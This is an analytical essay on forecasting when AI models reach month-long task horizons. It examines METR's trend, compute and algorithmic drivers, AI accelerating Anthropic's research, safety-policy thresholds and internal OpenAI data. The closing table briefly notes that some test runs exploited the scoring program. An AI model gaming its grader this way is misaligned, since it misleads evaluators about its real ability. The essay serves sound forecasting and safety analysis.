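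The paper gives two different end dates for its range. The introduction gives mid-2028 to mid-2031 as the period in which models reach a one-month time horizon, while the discussion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Only mid-2030 fits a two-year range centred on mid-2029. The discussion also mentions 11 frontier models where the results section has 12, so the passages probably come from different drafts. METR's January 2026 note gives the date as 2030.

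The trend of 2024 and 2025 gives much earlier dates, with about half of the probability in late 2026 or 2027, before the main range begins. Starting from o3 and doubling every 143 days likewise gives early November 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this version because it rests on only seven frontier models. But the dates differ so much that the choice between the two trends matters more than all the random errors in the main analysis.

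The chart with these results doesn't account for future changes in the trend or for doubts about whether performance on METR's tasks carries over to real work. Kwa and colleagues write in the caption that these two omissions are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". The 80% range therefore describes when the line would cross 167 hours if the old trend continued and the only errors were those included in the analysis. It doesn't mean that METR saw an 80% chance of one-month AI arriving between those dates.

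A forecaster can also account for the chance that the trend changes. Suppose the date has an 80% chance of falling in the range if the old trend continues, and a 20% chance if it changes. If the forecaster gives the trend a 50% chance of continuing, the total probability for the range is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. The 20% and 50% are guesses, but reporting 80% as the forecast also relies on a guess, that the trend is certain to continue.

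### How forecast errors grew for other technologies

We can estimate how often trends change by looking at many older ones. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, plastics and beer, and kept the 53 that showed clear improvement. For each possible past date, they made a forecast using only the data available by then and compared it with what happened, a method called hindcasting. Using six years of data for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

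Their forecasting method takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost and adds it to the latest value, once for each year ahead. It assumes a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm changes each year by the average amount plus a random shock that shifts its level permanently. A regression line instead assumes that deviations from it are temporary, so if its slope were known exactly, its forecasts would be as accurate for 20 years ahead as for one.

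In the random walk, the expected squared error after τ years, using m past yearly changes, is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot reduce. The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the average change exactly. The table gives the square root of their sum, which is roughly the size of the error in units of a typical yearly shock. It leaves out a constant multiplier that is larger when m is small.

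| Years ahead | From 5 yearly changes | From 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The real errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond traced the excess to autocorrelation, in this case a tendency for one unusually good year to follow another. They could explain the larger errors by adding autocorrelation to the model, although they note that some of the autocorrelation may come from using yearly average prices.

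The same approach gives a much wider range for the six invented models. Their average step is 0.6 doublings. Suppose that individual steps vary around this average by 0.5 doublings and that every deviation lasts. Two years is ten steps ahead, and there are five past steps, so τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/5 = 30. The 95% range is 2.78 × 0.5 × √30 = 7.6 doublings each way, a factor of about 190, compared with 21 from the regression formula. METR's points contain both lasting gains and measurement errors that disappear, so a realistic range is probably between the two.

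Farmer and Lafond's records include several changes of trend, and their hindcasts include the errors those changes caused. Even so, the method had no detectable bias for forecasts of up to 11 years. For longer forecasts, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than predicted, although far fewer records were long enough to test this. For these technologies, the long-run slope was a better guide than the recent one, as forecasts became more accurate when they used more years of data, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond could test properly.

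METR's chart is probably harder to forecast than these records. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to remove, so the published errors are probably a little too small, though Farmer and Lafond report that their main results didn't depend on which records they included. DNA sequencing improved fastest in their collection, with its cost falling by a factor of about 2.3 a year. METR's time horizons have grown by a factor of 3.3 a year even at the old rate. Technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks, so forecasters can't simply apply the errors for plastics or solar panels to AI.

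The results are more useful as an example of how to state a forecast. The price of solar panels had been falling by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond gave roughly a 5% chance that it would be at least as high in 2030 as in 2013. A reader can check a statement like this and use it in a plan, whereas a trend line extended through 2030 gives no such probability.

A second forecasting method that gives the same date may add little support for it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Forecasts of AI progress based on release dates and on computing power could fail in the same way, since computing power has also grown steadily over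 time.

### Damping the trend

Forecasters in business and economics often assume that a trend will gradually weaken. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a method that does this automatically. If the current trend is b per month, an ordinary forecast adds b for every month ahead. A damped forecast for h months ahead adds

b × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.95, each month's growth is 5% smaller than that of the month before. The total can never exceed b × φ/(1 − φ), which is 19 months of growth at the original rate.

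Gardner and McKenzie tested the damped trend method on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition run by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues. It was more accurate than similar methods with an undamped trend, particularly for forecasts far ahead. Gardner's later review, *Exponential smoothing*, concluded that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. *Why the damped trend works* added that forecasters who tried to choose the best method for each series had not improved on its accuracy. *Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2010) reported good results from numerous studies over twenty years.

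The next table shows the projection from 27 hours with damping applied, starting at a doubling time of 3.6 months. In one version, the growth rate falls towards METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months, and in the other it falls towards zero. Both use a φ of 0.95, chosen only as an illustration.

| Target | No damping | Fading towards the 7-month rate | Fading towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
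| 40 hours | 2.0 months | 2.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 167 hours | 9.5 months | 10.8 months | 13.4 months |
| 2,000 hours | 22.4 months | 29.5 months | never |

Damping hardly affects the date for a working week, and it delays the date for a working month by one to four months. The damped trend never reaches a working year, because growth that fades to zero at this rate stops at about 1,050 hours.

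The competition results don't show that METR's trend will fade. Most of the 1,001 series were business and economic statistics, and few of them grew exponentially for years. The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied are a closer comparison, and undamped trends had no detectable bias for them for about a decade. There is also no sign of fading in METR's data so far, where growth has been faster since 2024 than before.

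Damping is easier to justify for a steep slope estimated from one or two years of models than for a slope estimated from seven. Analysts usually notice a recent slope because it is unusually steep, and part of that steepness is likely to be chance. Fading the slope towards the long-run rate allows for this without assuming that progress will stop. If fading turns out to be wrong, it will have moved the forecast date for one-month tasks by only about six weeks.

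## Checking whether the causes of the trend will continue

A line on METR's chart uses only the date to predict how capable AI models will be, but models have improved because companies used more computing power, found better training methods and gathered more training data each year. Extending the line assumes that this progress will neither speed up nor slow down, and the projection is only as reliable as that assumption.

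### What grew along with the calendar

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest cause to measure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much compute OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025. On a log scale, the estimates form a nearly straight line, with almost the same slope as the line for the time horizons of OpenAI's models.

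That growth depends on money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 to date. Part of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share does, even if neither company grows faster than before.

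Better algorithms let a company reach the same performance with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the gain at about 3.5-fold a year, so a result that took 35 units of compute one year takes 10 the next. Researchers find these improvements by running experiments, which also use compute.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and most of METR's tasks are of that kind.

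A simple model shows how training data could lengthen time horizons. It treats a long task as a chain of steps, with the AI having the same chance p of failing at each step. The AI's chance of completing n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 0.69/p steps. That is 34 steps when p is 2% and 69 when p is 1%. Halving the failure rate doubles the time horizon, so if each year's extra examples cut the failure rate by the same percentage, time horizons grow exponentially. Companies can keep generating practice problems in coding and mathematics for as long as they can pay for the compute, but this is harder in fields where checking an answer takes an expert or a long wait.

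AI also contributes to AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Better models contribute more, so the trend could steepen even if spending does not change.

### How a compute slowdown would lengthen the doubling time

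Whitfill and colleagues replaced the date with compute. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, a number that rises as algorithms improve:

Y = F(A × C)

The growth rates of A and C add up, so the growth rate of the time horizon is

g(Y) = ε × (g(C) + g(A))

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%.

The next equation describes how algorithms improve. If E is the compute spent on experiments,

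dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

If A grows faster than this rate, ideas get harder to find faster than the number of experiments grows, so progress slows until the two rates match. At recent rates of compute growth, any gap shrinks by half within months.

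Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, so both grow at the same rate g:

g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons, which doubles their doubling time.

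Suppose, in round numbers, that time horizons and compute both double every seven months, which is about 1.7 doublings a year, and that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, which is about 1.8 doublings. Then ε is about 0.49. If compute growth halves and algorithmic progress halves with it, time horizons double every 14 months. If compute growth halves but algorithms keep improving at the same pace, time horizons double about every nine months. Most of the slowdown therefore depends on the assumption that algorithmic progress needs ever more compute for experiments.

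Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On log scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 results, after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks. Adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute raised this to 95%. However, the results flattened somewhat for the largest models, and many of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

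One forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for more distant targets because more of the remaining doublings fall after the slowdown.

The measurements of 2026 have made the 2033 date obsolete. Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of 27 hours in November, and even the old seven-month doubling time would bring models from there to one month by mid-2028. The method is still useful for more distant targets. The next table starts from 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months and shows what happens if compute growth halves in January 2028. The 80% row assumes that 80% time horizons are 2.3 doublings shorter than 50% ones, which is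 the middle of the range in METR's original data.

| Target | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours, 50% success | September 2027 | September 2027 | none |
| 167 hours, 80% success | May 2028 | September 2028 | 4 months |
| 2,000 hours, 50% success | October 2028 | July 2029 | 9 months |

Models are projected to reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours in October 2028 if compute keeps growing at its current rate, and in July 2029 if that rate halves in January 2028. Readers can check these conditions against companies' spending plans, which may change well before METR could measure a slowdown.

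The largest gap in the model is that it leaves out research labour. Algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, so adding researchers, human or AI, doesn't speed it up. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their model would no longer hold once such a process began. An appendix adds human labour as a second input. In the example with round numbers, if growth in labour had produced half of past algorithmic progress and continued at the same rate, halving compute growth would give a doubling time of 11 months instead of 14. If AI made research labour grow much faster, growth in time horizons might not slow at all.

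The model is also hard to reconcile with recent data. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, their growth can't speed up unless compute growth does. Yet METR's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four or less, which would require the growth rate of compute to have risen by at least three quarters.

### Was reinforcement learning a temporary boost?

According to an argument posted on LessWrong in early 2026, the speed-up came from scaling up reinforcement learning, without faster growth in total compute. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of training, so companies could increase it about tenfold a year while total compute grew about fourfold. That can't last, because if reinforcement learning's share of training compute starts at 1% and grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches 6% after two years, 39% after four, and 100% soon after five. Its growth would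 have to slow to about the rate of total compute well before then.

On this view, the doubling time would return from three and a half months to seven in 2026 or 2027, but the earlier gains would remain. After two years at the faster rate, time horizons would be about ten times longer than they would have been at the slower rate, so the trend would continue parallel to the old line but about two years ahead of it.

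The slowdown has not shown up yet. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost exactly the fast rate, nearly a year after the boost might have begun to fade. This counts against an early slowdown but not against one in 2027. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is still the main cause, since its growth may already have slowed while another cause took over. The most discussed candidate is AI's own work on AI research.

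### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect inside one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, did about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

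The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index's arbitrary units cancel out in this ratio, but the comparison still assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

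METR estimates overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier period, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The lower end of this range is justifiably below the statistical interval, because other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The choice of models matters here as much as it does on the time-horizon chart. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change in the rate. METR's chart also includes unreleased models, which make that reading hard to defend, and the latest of them helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the unreleased models may not all be independent evidence. dprkay noticed that two of them have the same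 dates as public models and took them to be versions of the same underlying models. Their scores differ from the public models' scores by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Another explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, is that OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If so, METR's comparison period already contains most of OpenAI's fast growth but little of Anthropic's, so pooling the companies would shrink the speed-up.

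The index is public, so outsiders can argue about it, but METR relied more on other evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a complete version might not settle the matter.

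### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR bases the estimate partly on its confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role when the acceleration began in late 2025. The rest of its reasoning is redacted.

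Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is about what results if progress doubles in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a log scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). A model of causes can evidently miss a change in the trend as badly as a straight line can, since less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

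Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards to see how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms. If algorithms produced half of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for total progress to double. If algorithms produced two thirds, it has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
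2. Better algorithms come from research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required increase keeps growing. Cotra's estimate for today is about tenfold.

A tenfold increase here means each researcher does ten days' work in one, which is more than a team of ten would manage. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, since Cotra's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and Lifland and colleagues warn that self-reports may be too optimistic.

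The assumption about experimental compute may be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44% for AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. Ruling out faster growth in *training* compute doesn't answer this objection, because experiments are a separate use of compute. This matters for projections because, if the speed-up needs extra compute as well as better AI, a limit on chips or money would slow it down.

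nostalgebraist asks whether the acceleration is a feedback effect at all, or just the reinforcement-learning boost reaching Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI. Few people credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when those assistants were much weaker, and each company has so far had one doubling of its slope. METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 partly supports this. The two explanations predict different things for 2027. A delayed boost should leave Anthropic's scores on a steeper but straight line, whereas research by ever better AI should keep making the line steeper.

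### A past slope as a safety threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, contains a threshold that depends on the slope of a capability trend. According to Cotra, under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating that research rather than from compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it.

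Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on a small difference. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

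No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Even the index slope from METR's autumn assessment has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and the ratio also depends on the baseline. METR's baseline runs for 19 months from March 2024. Cotra describes a comparison with the previous twelve months, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), describes one with a year ago. With a recent slope of 29 points a year, a baseline of 15 gives a ratio of 1.9. But the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate, so if some stretch of the earlier period rose by 18 points a year and counts as sustained, the ratio is only 1.6. If AI tools were already helping in the later months of the baseline, however, the rate without AI was lower and the true ratio is higher.

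There are also few models to measure. Anthropic fitted a line to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and it rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, released later in 2026, scored only about one point above that line, within the error bars. Someone judging the trend from the Opus models at that point would have seen no acceleration, although Mythos Preview had already scored well above the line.

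Delays make the threshold even harder to use. Researchers can work faster with a model only once it is available, and the models they build with its help appear months later. Analysts then need several of those models to establish a slope. If this takes six months and progress has doubled in speed, then before anyone can confirm the change, capabilities will have advanced as much as they used to in a year. The words "or expect" in the policy allow Anthropic to act sooner, but the decision then rests on a forecast made by the company that bears the burden of acting on it.

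### Would the acceleration compound?

Faster progress produces better AI researchers, which could speed up progress further. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose, as a gentler invented example, that progress now runs at twice the old rate, and that the rate doubles each time models make what used to be two years of progress. The first two years' worth takes 12 months, the second takes six and the third takes three, so six years' worth takes 21 months. It would take 36 months if the rate stayed at twice the old one, and about 25 months if the rate rose by only half each time.

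The result depends on the assumed gain per round, which so far can be estimated from only one round. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that are easy to run together. The assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, because models are already better at it than Davidson had thought and are improving faster. It is only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with compute held fixed. For that to happen, one trip around a feedback loop has to return more than it started with, and Davidson looks at each link:

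- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in labour, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
- **From more labour to more total research effort.** Progress doubled without running short of compute for experiments, which rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute. A shortage could still appear later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs, which no amount of labour can replace.
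- **From more research effort to better models.** Reinforcement learning brought more progress than expected for the effort, so this link looks slightly stronger.

Davidson's second point assumes that labour sped up but compute growth did not. If Tadepalli is right about experimental compute, the past year is weaker evidence on whether labour alone can keep progress accelerating. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without a compounding loop, and thinks society could not cope with that. A forecaster can therefore have some confidence that the line will get steeper, but be unsure whether it will keep getting steeper.

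## Judging what a projected score means for real work

If METR's line reaches 167 hours in September 2027, as projected, a model will have an even chance of completing a self-contained software or research task that takes a skilled newcomer a month. Even then, there might be no AI that can do a month of someone's job. According to Transformer, many posts that share the chart go much further, implying or stating that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

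To do the job, a model would have to succeed far more than half the time, handle unclear goals, use knowledge of the workplace, work with colleagues and do well on tasks whose results no program can check.

A time horizon can also understate how much real work an AI could do. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so it treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Someone who spends 20 minutes on each technical question answers about 500 in a 167-hour working month. An AI with a time horizon far below 167 hours could take over that job, provided it was reliable enough.

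### Reliability and the cost of checking

METR's note on limitations says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. The table shows what that means for a model with a 50% time horizon of 167 hours. It uses the average slope of METR's success curves, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The last column shows how much longer models would take to reach 167 hours at the higher success rate if time horizons double every 3.6 months.

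| Required success | Longest task | Extra wait for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 167 hours | none |
| 80% | 34 hours | 8 months |
| 90% | 13 hours | 13 months |
| 98% | 1.9 hours | 23 months |

The last row is only an illustration, because METR's suite is far too small to measure success rates that high. By the note's estimate, measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

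Low reliability matters less when checking is quick. Suppose an AI succeeds half the time, and a person checks each result and redoes the failures by hand. If checking takes 10% as long as doing the task, the person spends 60% of the original time on average. If checking takes 60% as long, the person spends 110% and would finish sooner without the AI. METR says in its note that turning time horizons into a gain in research speed would require data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves, which time horizons don't include.

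### Knowing the workplace and working with people

METR compares its tasks to work given to a new employee or a freelancer. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If that ratio held generally, a task that takes a contractor 167 hours, about a month of work, would take an insider 9 to 33 hours, or one to four working days. The ratio comes from a handful of tasks and is probably smaller for long projects, since a contractor has time to learn. Still, an employer who pictures a month of work by an experienced colleague is picturing a much harder task than one METR counts as a month.

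Real work is also messier than most test tasks. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR graded the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A code change can pass every test and still be too badly written for the program's owners to accept.

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. For now, much of the long work that AI completes is joint work with people. METR's chart doesn't measure this, because its task suite contains no collaboration.

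### Results that a program cannot check

Companies can use any task that a program can grade to train models with reinforcement learning. METR points out in its note that this makes it hard to build a test that a program can grade and that doesn't overestimate performance in real work.

Kinniment and colleagues added judgement tasks in November 2026 to try to test work that no program can grade. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, but fell short at designing evaluations and grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

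Two tasks, one of them graded by METR's own staff, are too little evidence to establish how far judgement lags behind coding. But they do show that a 27-hour time horizon on checkable tasks doesn't automatically carry over to the rest of a researcher's job. OpenAI's usage data are consistent with this, since high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output in August. That could also mean that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

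### Time horizons in other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model. For those, METR assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as on its own set of tasks, then found the time horizon that would produce the published score. These estimates can be badly wrong when they are far from the lengths of the benchmark's tasks.

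| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

The levels are now well out of date, but the differences still matter for projections. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the levels for both kinds of work double every four months, computer use stays about two years behind software, which is the lag METR reported. Self-driving has a longer doubling time, so no fixed correction to the software line would give the right date for it. In five years, a quantity that doubles every four months doubles 15 times, while one that doubles every 20 months doubles three times.

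A lag can also disappear quickly if it has one main cause. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. More accurate clicking alone could have produced a jump in scores that nobody would have predicted from earlier trends.

METR found little connection between the length of a video and the difficulty of questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put the length at which it answers half the questions correctly beyond 1,000 minutes, a figure that reflects the questions more than the model's ability. SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, had a similar problem. The price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, although price should be a fair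 guide to the hours a job takes.

METR found no area in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the nine benchmarks covers. Physical work can lag much further. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

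### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct challenge to projections of METR's line compares them with work inside AI companies. In November 2026, Naam compared the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI and Google with the length METR's scale would suggest. Naam estimated the METR length by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons.

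For the same models, the converted time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In a second comparison, which uses the frontier on 1 September, the converted time horizon of 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures must be about 12 and 9 minutes. If the first comparison used the same internal figures, its converted time horizons were between 6 and 7 hours. Naam also compared the companies' data with the original *AI 2027* scenario and got ratios of 111 and 114.

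OpenAI's figures come from its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published three days before Naam's post. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

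Neither task group has a success rate near 80%, but a logistic curve through the two rates gives a rough check. The next table places each rate at the middle of its group's range on a log scale.

| Unassisted success at OpenAI | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, which supports OpenAI's side of the comparison. This check doesn't cover Google's figure, for which Naam cites the model card of Gemini 4 Argon. The table is also consistent with Naam's report that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. But the 50% time horizon from the same data still grew fast, doubling about every five months, which is between METR's old and new rates.

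The 80% figures are much less certain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise in success may not be due only to better models.

Results varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is wrong to describe the second result as a 75% failure rate, because the 75% includes tasks that agents completed with some human help.

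### Converting one index into another

To convert ECI scores into time horizons, an analyst takes models that have both, plots the logarithm of the time horizon against the ECI score, and fits a line. The analyst can then use the line to estimate the time horizon of a new model that has only an ECI score. In an invented example, models scoring 140 have a time horizon of one hour and models scoring 150 have one of four hours. Every five points then doubles the time horizon, so the estimate for a model scoring 160 is 16 hours.

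A time horizon converted from a capability score has the errors of both measures. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that interval alone spans a factor of 2.6 in time horizon.

The number of time-horizon doublings that correspond to each ECI point may also change. If growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in 2024 and growth in METR's time horizons by only 40%, as Epoch AI estimates, each ECI point now corresponds to about a quarter fewer doublings than before. An analyst who kept using the old rate would predict 1.9 doublings for every 1.4 that occurred. After six actual doublings, the predicted time horizon would be more than four times the actual one.

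METR's own results are a check on Naam's conversion. In November, METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models at 50% success. On its original tasks, time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the same ratio holds, the best public models have 80% time horizons of roughly 5 to 7 hours, which matches the 6 to 7 hours used for the ratios of 33 and 41. The 26.7 hours in Naam's second comparison, if it is also an 80% figure, is about four to six times too high for public models. So the ratios of 133 and 177 probably contain a large conversion error, and the ratios of 33 and 41 are better evidence.

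### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

Both sides express their results in hours of human work, but they arrive at the hours differently.

| | METR's time horizons | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | a fixed, self-contained set | whatever researchers delegate |
| Human time | timed attempts and expert estimates | an AI classifier's estimates |
| Success | automatic scoring, no human help | an AI classifier's verdict, with help counted separately |
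| Left out | runs that exploited the scoring program | tasks with an uncertain outcome |

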